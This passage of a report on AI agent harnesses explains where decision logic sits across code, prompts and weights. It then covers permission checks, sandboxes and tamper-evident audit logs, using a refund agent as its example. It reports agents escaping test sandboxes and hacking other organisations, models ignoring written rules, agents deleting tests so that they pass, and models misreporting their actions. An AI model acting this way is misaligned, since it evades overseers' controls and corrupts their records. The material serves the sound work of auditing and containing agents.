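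SWE-Lego's fall to 8.4% in OpenCode is larger, but it happened because the model had learned to write tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not interpret, so most attempts contained no usable action. In mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Lego lost 15 points while its starting model lost 21, so fine-tuning did not increase dependence on the harness in every comparison. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the general pattern to planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. They acknowledge that the harnesses also differ in tool formats and context management, and that their experiments do not fully separate these causes.

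Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, studied the same effect in a setting small enough to calculate exactly. They trained a model with two billion weights on simple web tasks, in six different harnesses. For a perfectly trained model, they proved that

τ log [π(*a* | *s*) / π(*b* | *s*)] = *F*(*s*, *a*) − *F*(*s*, *b*)

*F*(*s*, *a*) is a score for taking action *a* in situation *s*. It combines the action's long-term value in that harness with how probable the action was before training, and τ is a constant that limits how far training moves the model. Under the equation, the model's probabilities reflect how strongly the harness favours one action over another, so the weights encode these preferences without containing any of the harness's code. Real training only approximates this result, but in each of the six harnesses, the model trained there came closest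 to the ideal preferences.

The team then reversed the order of the fields in the model's input, without changing their contents or the best action in any situation. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Presenting the menu of actions as a list did no harm. A reviewer comparing two versions of this harness would probably consider a change in field order harmless. Larger models may be less sensitive to such changes because they were trained on more formats.

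*CoTrace* (2026) reports a similar dependence in full-sized coding tasks. A fine-tuned model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent but 35.0% in a harness developed alongside the model. Attempts that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. Improvements written into a harness may be easier to reuse than those trained into a model's weights. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) took a harness that an automatic process had refined for GPT-5.4 and ran it unchanged with five other models or reasoning settings. All five scored 2.3 to 10.1 points higher than they had with the unrefined version. The test had 89 tasks, so the smallest gain amounts to two tasks.

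### Instructions that people can read

Written instructions can also replace removed code. A developer who deletes a line that runs the tests after each edit can write "Run the tests after each edit" in a file that the model reads at the start. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) searched 32,564 established open-source projects for such files. After removing false matches, they counted 2,853 projects with configuration for coding agents, or about 9%.

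Of these 2,853 projects, 90.6% had at least one context file, a document with a name like `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that the harness loads in every session. It typically covers how to build the project, what conventions to follow and how the code is organised. Only 158 projects had skills, which are instruction folders that a model opens when a task needs them. Skills can include scripts, but 85.5% of the 601 skills had no extra resources, and only 47 contained a script. Hooks, which run a script at a fixed point in the agent's work, appeared in fewer than 20% of the projects configured for any of the four main tools. Developers of open-source projects mostly customise their agents with text, though companies' private projects may differ.

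The February 2026 snapshot is already old for this field. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), a follow-up in the same line of research, contains 15,591 configuration items from 4,738 projects, though it also draws on a larger sample.

Written instructions are easier to review than weights. The files sit in the same version-control system as the code, so anyone can find out who changed which sentence and when. An auditor can also read the instructions from before and after an incident and compare them, which isn't practical with weights. But the files can contradict one another, and then no line of code determines which instruction the model will follow. Galster and colleagues warn of this risk in projects with several context files, and found 497 cases in which one file mainly referred the model to another.

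The model may also write text as it works, including plans as well as summaries, and some developers keep the plans in their projects. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examines these plan files, each of which describes one piece of intended work. A person can read a plan and correct it before the agent starts, which is a useful check on that task. However, a reviewer who assesses the agent before deployment cannot read plans it has not yet written.

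The human-written part can also shrink, as it did in Cursor's prompt for summaries and Freehand's short instructions. Developers then rely on the model's weights for decisions that text used to specify.

### Whether the model follows them

A written instruction affects an agent only through the model's response to it. Galster and colleagues cite a controlled study by Lulla and others in which a context file, `AGENTS.md`, reduced running time and token use while the agents completed about as many tasks. But the agents that Sankar and colleagues tested had the customer-service rules in their context and still made forbidden calls.

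In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han first used the prompt to tell agents to work offline. The DeepSeek and Qwen models still fetched published repairs in 71% of attempts, while Claude models did so in only 4 of 445, or about 1%. This difference suggests that the reliability of a written rule depends heavily on the weights. However, the audit does not show how often the models would have fetched repairs without any instruction, and not every model ran in the same harnesses. After Liu and Han moved the condition "from the prompt to the network layer", the rate was zero for every model.

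Teams of agents provide a more controlled test. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

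No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27, which costs

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

even if the program never treats a healthy person. The agents therefore had to sacrifice lives or money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models.

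The researchers then tried different instructions. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document specifying what safety required and name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level with every model. A safety lead without the document worked for three of the five models but unevenly for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The document alone gave modest and inconsistent improvements.

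Several instructions that look just as sensible did not close the gap, including telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety and having the agents review one another's work for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own module. They were less likely to test the assembled program and more likely to ignore or explain away the faults they found.

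These results matter for auditing because the effects of the instructions are hard to predict, even though the text is easy to read. A reviewer comparing the two versions might well have preferred the one that made everybody responsible. The experiments covered only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict, so another model might respond differently to the same instructions.

### A test for locating decision logic

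An agent's behaviour depends on code, text and weights together, so people can disagree about which of them accounts for a given decision. An experiment can help by varying one while holding the other two fixed, then checking whether the behaviour changes more than it does between runs where all three stay the same.

The shop can test how its rule that staff must approve refunds above $100 is enforced by changing the weights, the text or the code. To change the weights, it runs the same agent with another model. The workflow still sends every large claim to an employee, but in the loop with the rule in its policy, the new model may pay some claims without asking. To change the text, the shop deletes the sentence about approval. If the agent stops asking, that sentence was causing it to ask. If it keeps asking, the behavior probably comes from the weights, or from another sentence that implies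 the same thing. To change the code, the shop adds the check to `pay_refund`. If unapproved refunds then stop regardless of the model and the policy, the code now enforces the rule.

The experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues come close to a full test of this kind for planning. They used one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and varied the plan it received, its weights and its harness one at a time. To change the weights, they collected 576 Claude Code runs in which another model had written a plan and then fixed the bug, and trained Qwen3-Coder to produce the same replies. This training resembles the reinforcement learning formula with a factor of 1 for every successful run and 0 for every discarded one.

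| What varied | What stayed the same | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Text: no plan, then a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code; original weights | 42.8%, then 57.8% |
| Weights: original, then fine-tuned | Claude Code; no separate plan | 42.8%, then 52.8% |
| Harness: Claude Code, then mini-SWE-agent | Fine-tuned weights; no separate plan | 52.8%, then 39.2% |

A good plan in the context raised the score by 15 points without any change to the weights or the harness. Training raised it by 10 points with no separate plan in the context. Written guidance that a developer could supply therefore had about as large an effect as a habit in the weights. The training also gave the model general practice in fixing bugs, so planning may account for only part of the 10 points.

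The harness comparison is harder to interpret because the original model also did worse in mini-SWE-agent, scoring 35.4%. Fine-tuning added 3.8 points there and 1.6 points in OpenCode, gains small enough to be chance on this benchmark. The fine-tuned model scored 54.6% in a later release of Claude Code, so it kept its abilities after an update to the harness it had learned them in. The evidence that they carry over to other harnesses is much weaker. Replacing a harness also replaces its prompts and tool descriptions, so the last row of the table changes both code and text.

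A pass rate can miss changes that a record of the agent's steps would reveal. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), the model Kimi K3 did planning tasks with and without an improved harness. Its score rose only from 0.418 to 0.476, but its average number of steps fell from 19.7 to 8.4. The weights were the same, so the harness greatly changed how the agent worked. Likewise, for the refund rule, the shop should count requests for approval rather than satisfied customers.

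The test can also fail when the same logic sits in two places. If the model has a strong habit of seeking approval and the policy also requires it, deleting the sentence changes nothing, and someone might conclude that the sentence never mattered. Varying two things separately and then together can reveal such overlap. *Harness-R1* (2026) gives average success rates on three benchmarks for all four combinations:

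| | Original weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 44.3% | 59.2% |
| Edited harness | 53.6% | 64.2% |

Editing the harness added 9.3 points and training added 14.9. If these gains were independent, the two together would have raised the score from 44.3% to 68.5%, but it reached only 64.2%. Training may have already taught the model some of what the edited harness supplied, or the remaining tasks may have been harder, which could explain the 4.3-point shortfall.

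Even strong models take over only part of the work done by the code that a thin harness removes. *Harness-1* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 as a search agent in three harnesses. In a minimal loop that did not select, compress or deduplicate search results, the model kept 51.1% of the relevant material. In the richest harness, with the same weights, it kept 84.9%.

### Whether anything really moved

When decision logic is said to move from code into weights, the model has often learned a different procedure from the one that was deleted. Reinforcement learning like Cursor's mainly rewards the result, so the model can adopt any way of working that scores well. Composer's short summaries, for example, do not follow the dozen sections of the old prompt. Mu and colleagues proved that harnesses with different rewards, or in which actions have different effects, can produce the same ideal policy. Watching an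 agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to establish which procedure it learned.

Some deleted rules are not replaced. Rajasekaran dropped context resets and did not have to replace them, because Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up its work too early.

In other cases, developers do try to copy procedures into the weights. *HarnessX* alternates between improving the harness and training the model on runs from successive versions of it, so that the model picks up strategies from each. This added 4.7 points to the gain from improving the harness alone. But a model may learn something other than what its examples contain. Thangarajah and colleagues trained one version of their model only on the planning phase of the 576 runs. This made the model better at fixing bugs even when it didn't write a separate plan. It fixed 53.8% of bugs without one and 53.2% with one.

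The objection is right that the model may not have learned the original procedure, and this makes the agent harder to review. The deleted code would still describe what the agent does if the model had learned the workflow exactly, but because it may have learned something else, a reviewer can't rely on that code as documentation. Control over the decision has still moved to the model. Line 7 of the refund workflow determined whether a large claim went to staff, whereas the model's reply determines this in the loop with its rules in the prompt.

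The shop can still compare the loop against the old code. It could run both on a thousand past claims and examine every case in which the loop paid and the workflow would have asked an employee. If it found none, it would know that the two agree on claims like those, but it would still lack line 7's guarantee about other claims.

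## The code that remains: permissions, sandboxes and recovery

When the model chooses its own steps, only enforcement code can give a guarantee like the one line 7 gives in the refund workflow. In a large product, this code is alongside other code that recovers from failures, manages the context and shows people what the agent is doing.

### Half a million lines around a loop

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a product. It analyses the Claude Code source code that Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*), which it puts at about 512,000 lines in 1,884 files. The paper describes a simple agent loop at the centre, which the terminal program, the code editor extension and the developer kit all use.

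Much of the surrounding code handles failures. If a reply reaches the length limit, the harness can retry with a higher limit, up to three times a turn. If the history is about to overflow the context, the harness first replaces oversized tool results with references. It then applies stronger measures one by one, and has the model summarise the history only as a last resort. If the main model fails, the harness can switch to a fallback model. This switch matters to an auditor because, partway through a task, it replaces the weights that choose the next step. A reviewer can tell from the code when a switch may happen, but not how the second model will continue the first one's work.

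### The 1.6% estimate

Liu and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of the code is decision logic and that the other 98.4% is "operational harness". The project's summary page, VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, states without qualification that "only 1.6%" of the codebase is AI decision logic.

The 1.6% figure has a weak basis. The paper sorts its evidence into three grades: Anthropic's documentation, specific files and functions in the code, and reconstruction from community analysis or inference. The figure belongs to the third. The paper attributes it to an unnamed community analysis and doesn't list the files counted as decision logic, so readers can't repeat the count.

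The total number of lines is also uncertain, since *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives about 163,000 for the same version. According to *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), the file that contains the loop has 1,729 lines, which is 0.3% of the larger total and 1.1% of the smaller. If the estimate refers to the larger total, there are about 8,200 lines of decision logic. That is nearly five times the length of the loop's file, and it is unclear what the remaining decision logic would be.

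Even a careful line count would show little about what determines the agent's behaviour, because the model's weights are not in the codebase and so add nothing to the 1.6%. *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent* points out that the same harness would fail with a weaker model, although its line count would stay the same.

Lines of code also differ greatly in their effect. In Claude Code, the file that starts and sets up the program is about 12 times the size of the one containing the loop, yet it has little to do with how the agent repairs a bug. But a short piece of recovery code can matter a lot, as OpenCode's handling of cut-off replies probably did in Liu and Han's tests.

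The summary page also calls the 98.4% "deterministic infrastructure". Deterministic code always produces the same result from the same input, but several parts of this infrastructure call a model to write last-resort summaries, pick which memory files to load and, in one mode, judge whether a command is safe.

### One shell command, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and the model returns a request to run `npm test`. The table, based on the analysis by Liu and colleagues, shows how the harness handles that request. The order of the steps varies somewhat with the settings, and some checks run at the same time.

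| Step | What happens | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model returns the command | Weights |
| Hooks | Scripts installed by the user or a company can block the command, change it or require approval | Code, or a model if the hook calls one |
| Rules | The harness compares the command with lists of denied and allowed actions | Code |
| Mode | If no rule settles the matter, the current permission mode determines what happens next | Code |
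| Classifier | In auto mode, a model reads the conversation and the command, then returns "allow", "deny" or "ask" | Weights |
| Approval | In the default mode, the user allows or refuses the command | A person |
| Sandbox | If the sandbox is on, the command runs with restricted access to files and the network | Code |
| Record | The harness adds the request and the result to a file | Code |

A rule that denies an action always overrides one that allows it, even if the permission is more specific. If one rule denies all shell commands and another allows `npm test`, the harness refuses `npm test`. A hook's approval does not override a denial either. In principle, a reviewer can therefore learn what this step will always block by reading only the list of denials.

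Permission rules for commands apply to the command's text. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under "test", and a coding agent can usually edit that file. A rule that allows `npm test` therefore allows anything the script might do. A sandbox covers this case better because it restricts the running program, regardless of the command that started it. It only helps if it is turned on and the command is not exempt.

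After a refusal, the model may find a safer method or propose a different command with the same effect. A limit on effects, such as "no writing outside this folder", is therefore more useful to a reviewer than a list of forbidden commands.

The approval step depends on the user's attention. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of permission requests, which does not by itself prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. But users also let the agent proceed automatically more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of the time in their first 50 sessions to more than 40% by their 750th. Liu and colleagues conclude that a product cannot rely on approval as its only safeguard, and cite an estimate that sandboxing cut the number of requests by 84%. In the refund workflow, `ask_staff` likewise guarantees that an employee answered, but not that they read the claim carefully.

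### Checks that fail together

Claude Code has seven layers of protection, and any one of them can block an action. Several layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss one harmful command in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one harmful command in a thousand. Now suppose that in 1% of cases a common fault disables all three. The share that gets through becomes

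0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

which is eleven times as high.

These numbers are invented, but Claude Code's layers do share weaknesses. Checking commands takes time and running a classifier costs money, so pressure to save both can weaken several layers at once. Liu and colleagues cite security researchers who found that the harness stopped checking each part of a command against the deny rules when the command had more than 50 parts. It asked the user for one general approval instead, because the full check had frozen the interface. Someone who had read only the deny rules would have overestimated the protection they gave.

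A check can also fail if a program starts its parts in the wrong order. Two vulnerabilities in Claude Code arose because the harness ran a project's hooks and connected to its outside tools before asking whether the user trusted the project. Even correct permission rules would not have helped, because they were not yet active. Anthropic fixed both vulnerabilities within weeks of learning about them. To find such a fault, a reviewer has to trace the program's entire startup, which is much harder in a large codebase.

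The source code also doesn't show which of its parts are in use. Developers can switch features on or off when they build the product, and one build may lack the classifier. The model may have as few as three tools in the simplest mode and more than 40 in a full internal build. A company that relies on a review therefore needs to know that it is running the same version and settings that were reviewed.

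### Limits, and what happens within them

A reviewer can establish limits on what an agent can do by reading the enforcement code. If a sandbox allows writing only in the project folder and blocks the network, the reviewer can conclude that the agent's commands cannot change other files or send data over the network. This assumes that the operating system applies the restrictions correctly and that every command runs inside the sandbox. If so, the conclusion holds for any model, including future ones.

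The same review cannot show what the agent will do within the limits. An agent asked to fix a failing test might repair the faulty function or delete the test. Either way, it edits a file in the project folder, and `npm test` then reports no failures. The developer could add a rule against changing test files, but then the agent couldn't correct a test that is itself wrong. Deciding which file is at fault is part of the task the developer gave the model.

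A harness can return a correct and harmless answer after a run that accessed unauthorised resources or passed information to the wrong agent, as Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. Checking only final answers would miss this, so enforcement code has to check the actions themselves.

Limits on what an agent can do also don't show what it did. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* (2026) makes this point about Codex's approval policies and sandbox, and recommends having the operating system's kernel make a separate record, which would be harder for an agent to tamper with.

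### Phases in Claude Code, isolation in Codex

Developers can also combine enforcement with some control over the order of the work. In their study of eleven harnesses, Barbaste and colleagues contrast Claude Code, which prescribes phases of work, with Codex, which relies on existing operating system features to isolate the agent, such as Seatbelt on a Mac, and Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux.

A reviewer can learn something about the order of an agent's steps from a prescribed phase, at least where code enforces it. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the model has to write a plan, and the harness does not carry it out until the user approves. Isolation gives the reviewer no such information, but its limits apply whatever order the agent works in.

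Codex later gained more structure: a preset for planning, defined roles for sub-agents, and a classifier called Guardian. By July 2026 it combined policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and sandboxes for three operating systems. So the trend towards less structure that Anthropic and Vercel describe is not universal. The additions also do not all help reviewers equally, because reviewers can work out a policy rule's effect by reading it, while a classifier's verdict comes from its weights.

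Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the harnesses with versions from a few months earlier and found that developers were moving behavioural policy out of prompts and into configuration. This change also helps reviewers, because a setting that code reads and applies has a definite effect, unlike a sentence in a prompt.

Other harnesses put their safeguards elsewhere or have few. mini-SWE-agent limits only the cost and the number of steps. OpenHands runs the whole agent in a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine. Aider relies on version control so that people can undo its changes to code.

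### Policies that the agent writes

So far, people have written the code that remains. In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) describe ext, a harness they built at the University of Texas at Austin, in which the agent writes some of that code. Products such as Claude Code and Codex use fixed settings for when to compact the history, how to request a summary and how much reasoning the model should do. Wang and Akella argue that the agent knows more about its current task than the product's developers could, so it may choose better settings.

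In ext, the agent writes policies for its own execution. Before the harness loads a policy, a verifier must prove that it satisfies specified rules. The idea comes from eBPF, a part of Linux that lets people add small programs to the running kernel. Linux loads each program only if it can first establish, among other things, that the program will finish and will use only memory it is allowed to access.

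Wang and Akella demonstrate ext by having Claude Opus 5.5 build a server for a social network with a context budget of 100,000 tokens. Claude Code ends a session if the context fills up again right after compaction three times in a row. In the demonstration, the timing of compaction determined whether the agent finished the build. They ran each setup once, so the result illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that agents generally write better policies than developers do.

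For auditing, ext falls between fixed code and weights. A reviewer cannot read the policies before deployment, just as they cannot read the workflow scripts that Claude Code can generate. But they can read the rules and examine the verifier, which tells them something about every policy that will load. Part of the decision logic is also in code again, so people can read it afterwards.

How useful the proof is depends on the rules. For example, a rule could require every compaction policy to keep the user's messages word for word, and a program could verify that. It is hard to imagine a rule that would let a program prove that the model's summary of everything else is accurate.

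### Whether enforcement is enough

Isolated environments can fail to contain agents, which weakens one possible defence of thin harnesses, that nobody needs to audit the model's choices if enforcement code keeps their consequences within acceptable limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures from the same summer that Anthropic and Meta systems also hacked other organisations during tests.

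These events are strong evidence that a sandbox isn't sufficient merely because it exists. Containing a capable agent is harder than preventing ordinary accidents. If only one command in a million would expose a flaw in the sandbox, a program that runs commands for other reasons will probably never hit it, but an agent looking for a way around an obstacle may find it in an afternoon. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore no evidence that the sandbox will contain such an agent.

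When developers remove workflow code, enforcement must be stronger. A model in a pipeline like Agentless has no command line with which to probe its surroundings, whereas a model in a loop can try anything its tools allow, and try again after each refusal. A developer who deletes the workflow's fixed steps therefore loses protection for the sandbox as well as a description of the work.

In *Agent harness engineering: Separating model capabilities from enforcement*, an article for Red Hat, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) cite the July incident as a reason for stronger harnesses. They argue that capabilities are moving into the model, while developers must enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy as infrastructure. But developers can't strengthen a harness just by adding code. Wang and Akella describe many parts of existing harnesses as hard to get right and say they take a lot of work to audit,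 and the faults in Claude Code came from interactions that are easy to miss in half a million lines. If enforcement code must now provide protection that workflow code used to help provide, developers need to keep it small, separate it from the rest of the product, and verify it.

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with proofs that denials always take precedence, that commands cannot escape the sandbox, and that a resumed session does not inherit old permissions. The proofs about denials and resumed sessions concern the harness's own logic and look fairly tractable. The sandbox proof also depends on the operating system, which is far larger than any harness.

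Work on such proofs has begun with the policies themselves. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes how to check permission changes in OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox for agents. A long-running agent may need new permissions many times, and people cannot review every change carefully. A program called a solver can instead look for an action *r* such that

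new policy allows *r* ∧ agreed limit forbids *r*

If the solver proves that the new policy allows no action the limit forbids, nobody has to check the policy by hand. If it finds such an action, a person can look at it and decide. Suppose the limit lets an agent read from a company's code server but not write to it. A new policy that allows every kind of request to the server would fail, and the solver would produce a write request as the counterexample.

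This works only if the policy language is simple enough. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches a correct answer. No procedure can guarantee this for policies written in an ordinary programming language.

A proof about a policy does not show that the sandbox applies it properly. *Tether* (2026) addresses both the policy and its enforcement. It combines a small policy language and machine-checked verification of its policy engine with a component that runs commands in isolation and tracks the processes they start, the files they use and their network calls. Its developers also test the isolation by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs. This can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain.

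The part that people must read can be small. The customer-service rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean are about a thousandth the length of Claude Code, and a reviewer could read them in a day.

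## Reconstructing what an agent did from its records

Enforcement code limits what an agent can do, but the shop still needs records to find out what happened if a customer complains that its agent paid a refund it should not have paid. A loop's records have to contain more than a workflow's because the loop's code determines fewer of the steps in advance.

### A workflow's trace and a loop's trace

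Suppose an auditor examines a $250 refund, and both versions of the refund agent kept a trace:

```
Workflow                     Loop
check_identity    passed     check_identity    passed
open_account      done       open_account      done
model: claim      $250       pay_refund        $250
model: verdict    yes
pay_refund        $250
```

The auditor can compare the workflow's trace with the nine lines of code. Line 7 sends every claim above $100 to an employee, so `ask_staff` should appear before `pay_refund`. Since it doesn't, either the log is incomplete or the shop was running different code.

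The loop's code permits this order of calls and every other order, so a missing step is not an anomaly. The auditor needs a separately stated policy that is precise enough to apply to a log. The sentence in the prompt about asking staff could become:

for every payment *p* with amount(*p*) > 100, there is an approval *a* such that order(*a*) = order(*p*), amount(*a*) = amount(*p*) and time(*a*) < time(*p*)

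Someone has to write a rule like this for each requirement that the workflow's order of steps used to guarantee, and often no code enforces these rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. For those rules, the trace is the main evidence of whether the agent complied.

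Checking the rule about staff approval requires four facts from the log: the order, the amount, the approval and the time. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues ran existing logs from agent benchmarks through a program that checks such rules. Shah and Kathrotia report that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Companies may keep better logs than benchmark developers.

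Research on trading agents has similar gaps. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked studies for five things a reviewer needs in order to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. By the paper's provisional count, the most any study recorded was three.

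### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* whether the action complied with a policy, *r* who or what was responsible, and *σ* the record's protection against tampering. Each element requires a different property of the system. The table gives examples of these properties for the refund agent.

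| Dimension | What the auditor must be able to establish | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log shows a call to `pay_refund` but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, refusals and approvals | The log omits that staff declined the claim and the agent then submitted it again in different words |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | The log has no field for staff approval |
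| Responsibility attribution | Which people and components led to the action | The log names the sub-agent that paid, but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

A policy check has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if none of the relevant entries contains a field the rule requires. So a shop that logs ten million model calls but no approvals can't determine whether its agent obeyed the $100 rule. The framework covers only rules that a program can check, so it can't determine whether a refund was fair.

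### What tests of current systems have found

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, each using software developed within their own group. In the study of code before deployment, a program scanned six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and the code behind Smallville. It reported 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. A tool that runs any command does this by design, so the program would probably flag the central tool of many thin harnesses.

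The 617 findings are only indirect evidence about auditing, because a tool's security, such as whether it validates input, doesn't determine whether it keeps a good log. The team describes the scan as a lower bound because projects that lack basic security probably don't meet the stricter requirements of an audit either.

The second study tested whether a harness can check and record actions without slowing the agent down. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, compares it with the policy, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It adds every decision to a signed log. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500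 harmless calls. Its log identifies the component that made a call, but not the whole chain of agents that led to it.

For cases where the log is missing, the team tested a way to work out which agent wrote which part of a text. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts its word probabilities according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can later look for the resulting patterns. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, it scored only about 22% to 24% on a measure of agent-level attribution, while the other methods scored at most about 4%. A developer has to build the method in before the run, and it can't show whether an agent had approval or whether someone altered a record.

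Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully audit any one system. Their results show that good logging has acceptable overhead, but not that an auditor could use the logs to reach a sound verdict after a real incident.

### One entry in a tamper-evident log

Shah and Kathrotia propose a common format for log entries. The harness writes one each time information crosses a boundary, for example when a tool result enters the context, when the harness shortens the history, or when a tool runs. The $250 refund might produce this entry:

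| Field | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Session 4417, step 9, 14:03:22, hash of the previous entry | When the call happened and what came before it |
| Action | `pay_refund`, order 5512, $250 | Exactly what the harness ran |
| Authority | Requested by the model for the refunds team; staff approval 310, used once | Whether someone approved the payment, and whether the agent has used the approval before |
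| Inputs | Identifiers and hashes of the customer's message (untrusted) and the account record (trusted) | Where the information behind the call came from |
| Outputs | Identifier and hash of the receipt, with a pointer to the full text | What came back, and which later steps used it |
| Checks | `staff_approved`: yes, determined by code | Which controls ran, and whether code or a model gave the answer |
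| State | Identifiers of the saved history, memory and server session | Whether a later rollback restored everything |

The harness has to write the log itself, because the model may misreport what it read or did. It must also keep the log where the agent can't change it.

The hashes make deletions visible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and changing the data almost always changes that value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. A toy version is enough to explain the principle. Give each entry's contents a number (12, 45, 30 and 7 in this example) and calculate

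hash = (3 × previous hash + contents) mod 100

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check passes | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | Account opened | 12 | 81 |
| 3 | Staff decline the refund | 81 | 73 |
| 4 | Agent pays $250 | 73 | 26 |

Suppose someone deletes entry 3 to hide the employee's refusal. Entry 4 still lists 73 as the previous hash, but the entry before it now has the hash 81. If they change 73 to 81, the hash of entry 4 becomes 50 instead of 26, and entry 5 no longer matches. To hide the deletion, they would have to recalculate the hashes in every later entry.

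Someone who controls the whole log can do that. Nian and colleagues therefore rank log protection from 0 to 3. A log at level 0 has no protection, one at level 1 only accepts additions, one at level 2 has chained hashes, and one at level 3 also has digital signatures, which outsiders can verify. A plain text file on the user's machine, like the one Claude Code keeps, is at level 0 unless something else protects it.

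A chain does not reveal that someone has cut off the most recent entries, because no later entry contains their hashes. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party. Chained hashes also can't reveal a payment that the harness never recorded. To find one, the shop can compare its log with the payment provider's statement. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which a trading agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800.

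### Where thin harnesses lose evidence

Even when a bare loop saves every message, the model may no longer have had some of them when it acted. Suppose a user writes at step 2 that the agent must not contact a customer by phone, the harness compacts the history into a summary at step 40, and the agent calls the customer at step 60. If the summary omitted the instruction, an auditor reading the full transcript might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it.

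Compaction probably often drops restrictions that users have stated. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which it preserved an average of only 17% of them. A separate step that extracted the restrictions and kept them in the context preserved most of them. The log should contain the summary, the original, and a list of the restrictions that survived. If a model learned to summarise in training, as Cursor's did, the auditor may have no written criteria to check the summary against.

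In Freehand, the model edits its own history file. Unless the harness keeps another copy, the agent can delete part of the evidence about its run while trying only to save space. The edit may be an ordinary command, so the harness has to watch the file to know that a compaction has happened.

Memory that carries over between sessions can lose information about its sources. A shop's customer might write, "Your manager said I can have refunds over $100." The model might save this as "Customer may have refunds over $100", and an agent might act on it a month later. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which stored claims gained more authority than their sources had in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. An auditor also needs a link from the memory to the original message, so the shop must keep that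 message for as long as it keeps the memory.

Delegation creates another gap because a sub-agent has its own context, so its log may show a payment without the task or permissions that the main agent gave it. The agents may also use one approval several times, for instance by retrying a payment after a crash. Each payment looks authorised on its own, so an auditor can detect the reuse only by counting how often the approval was used.

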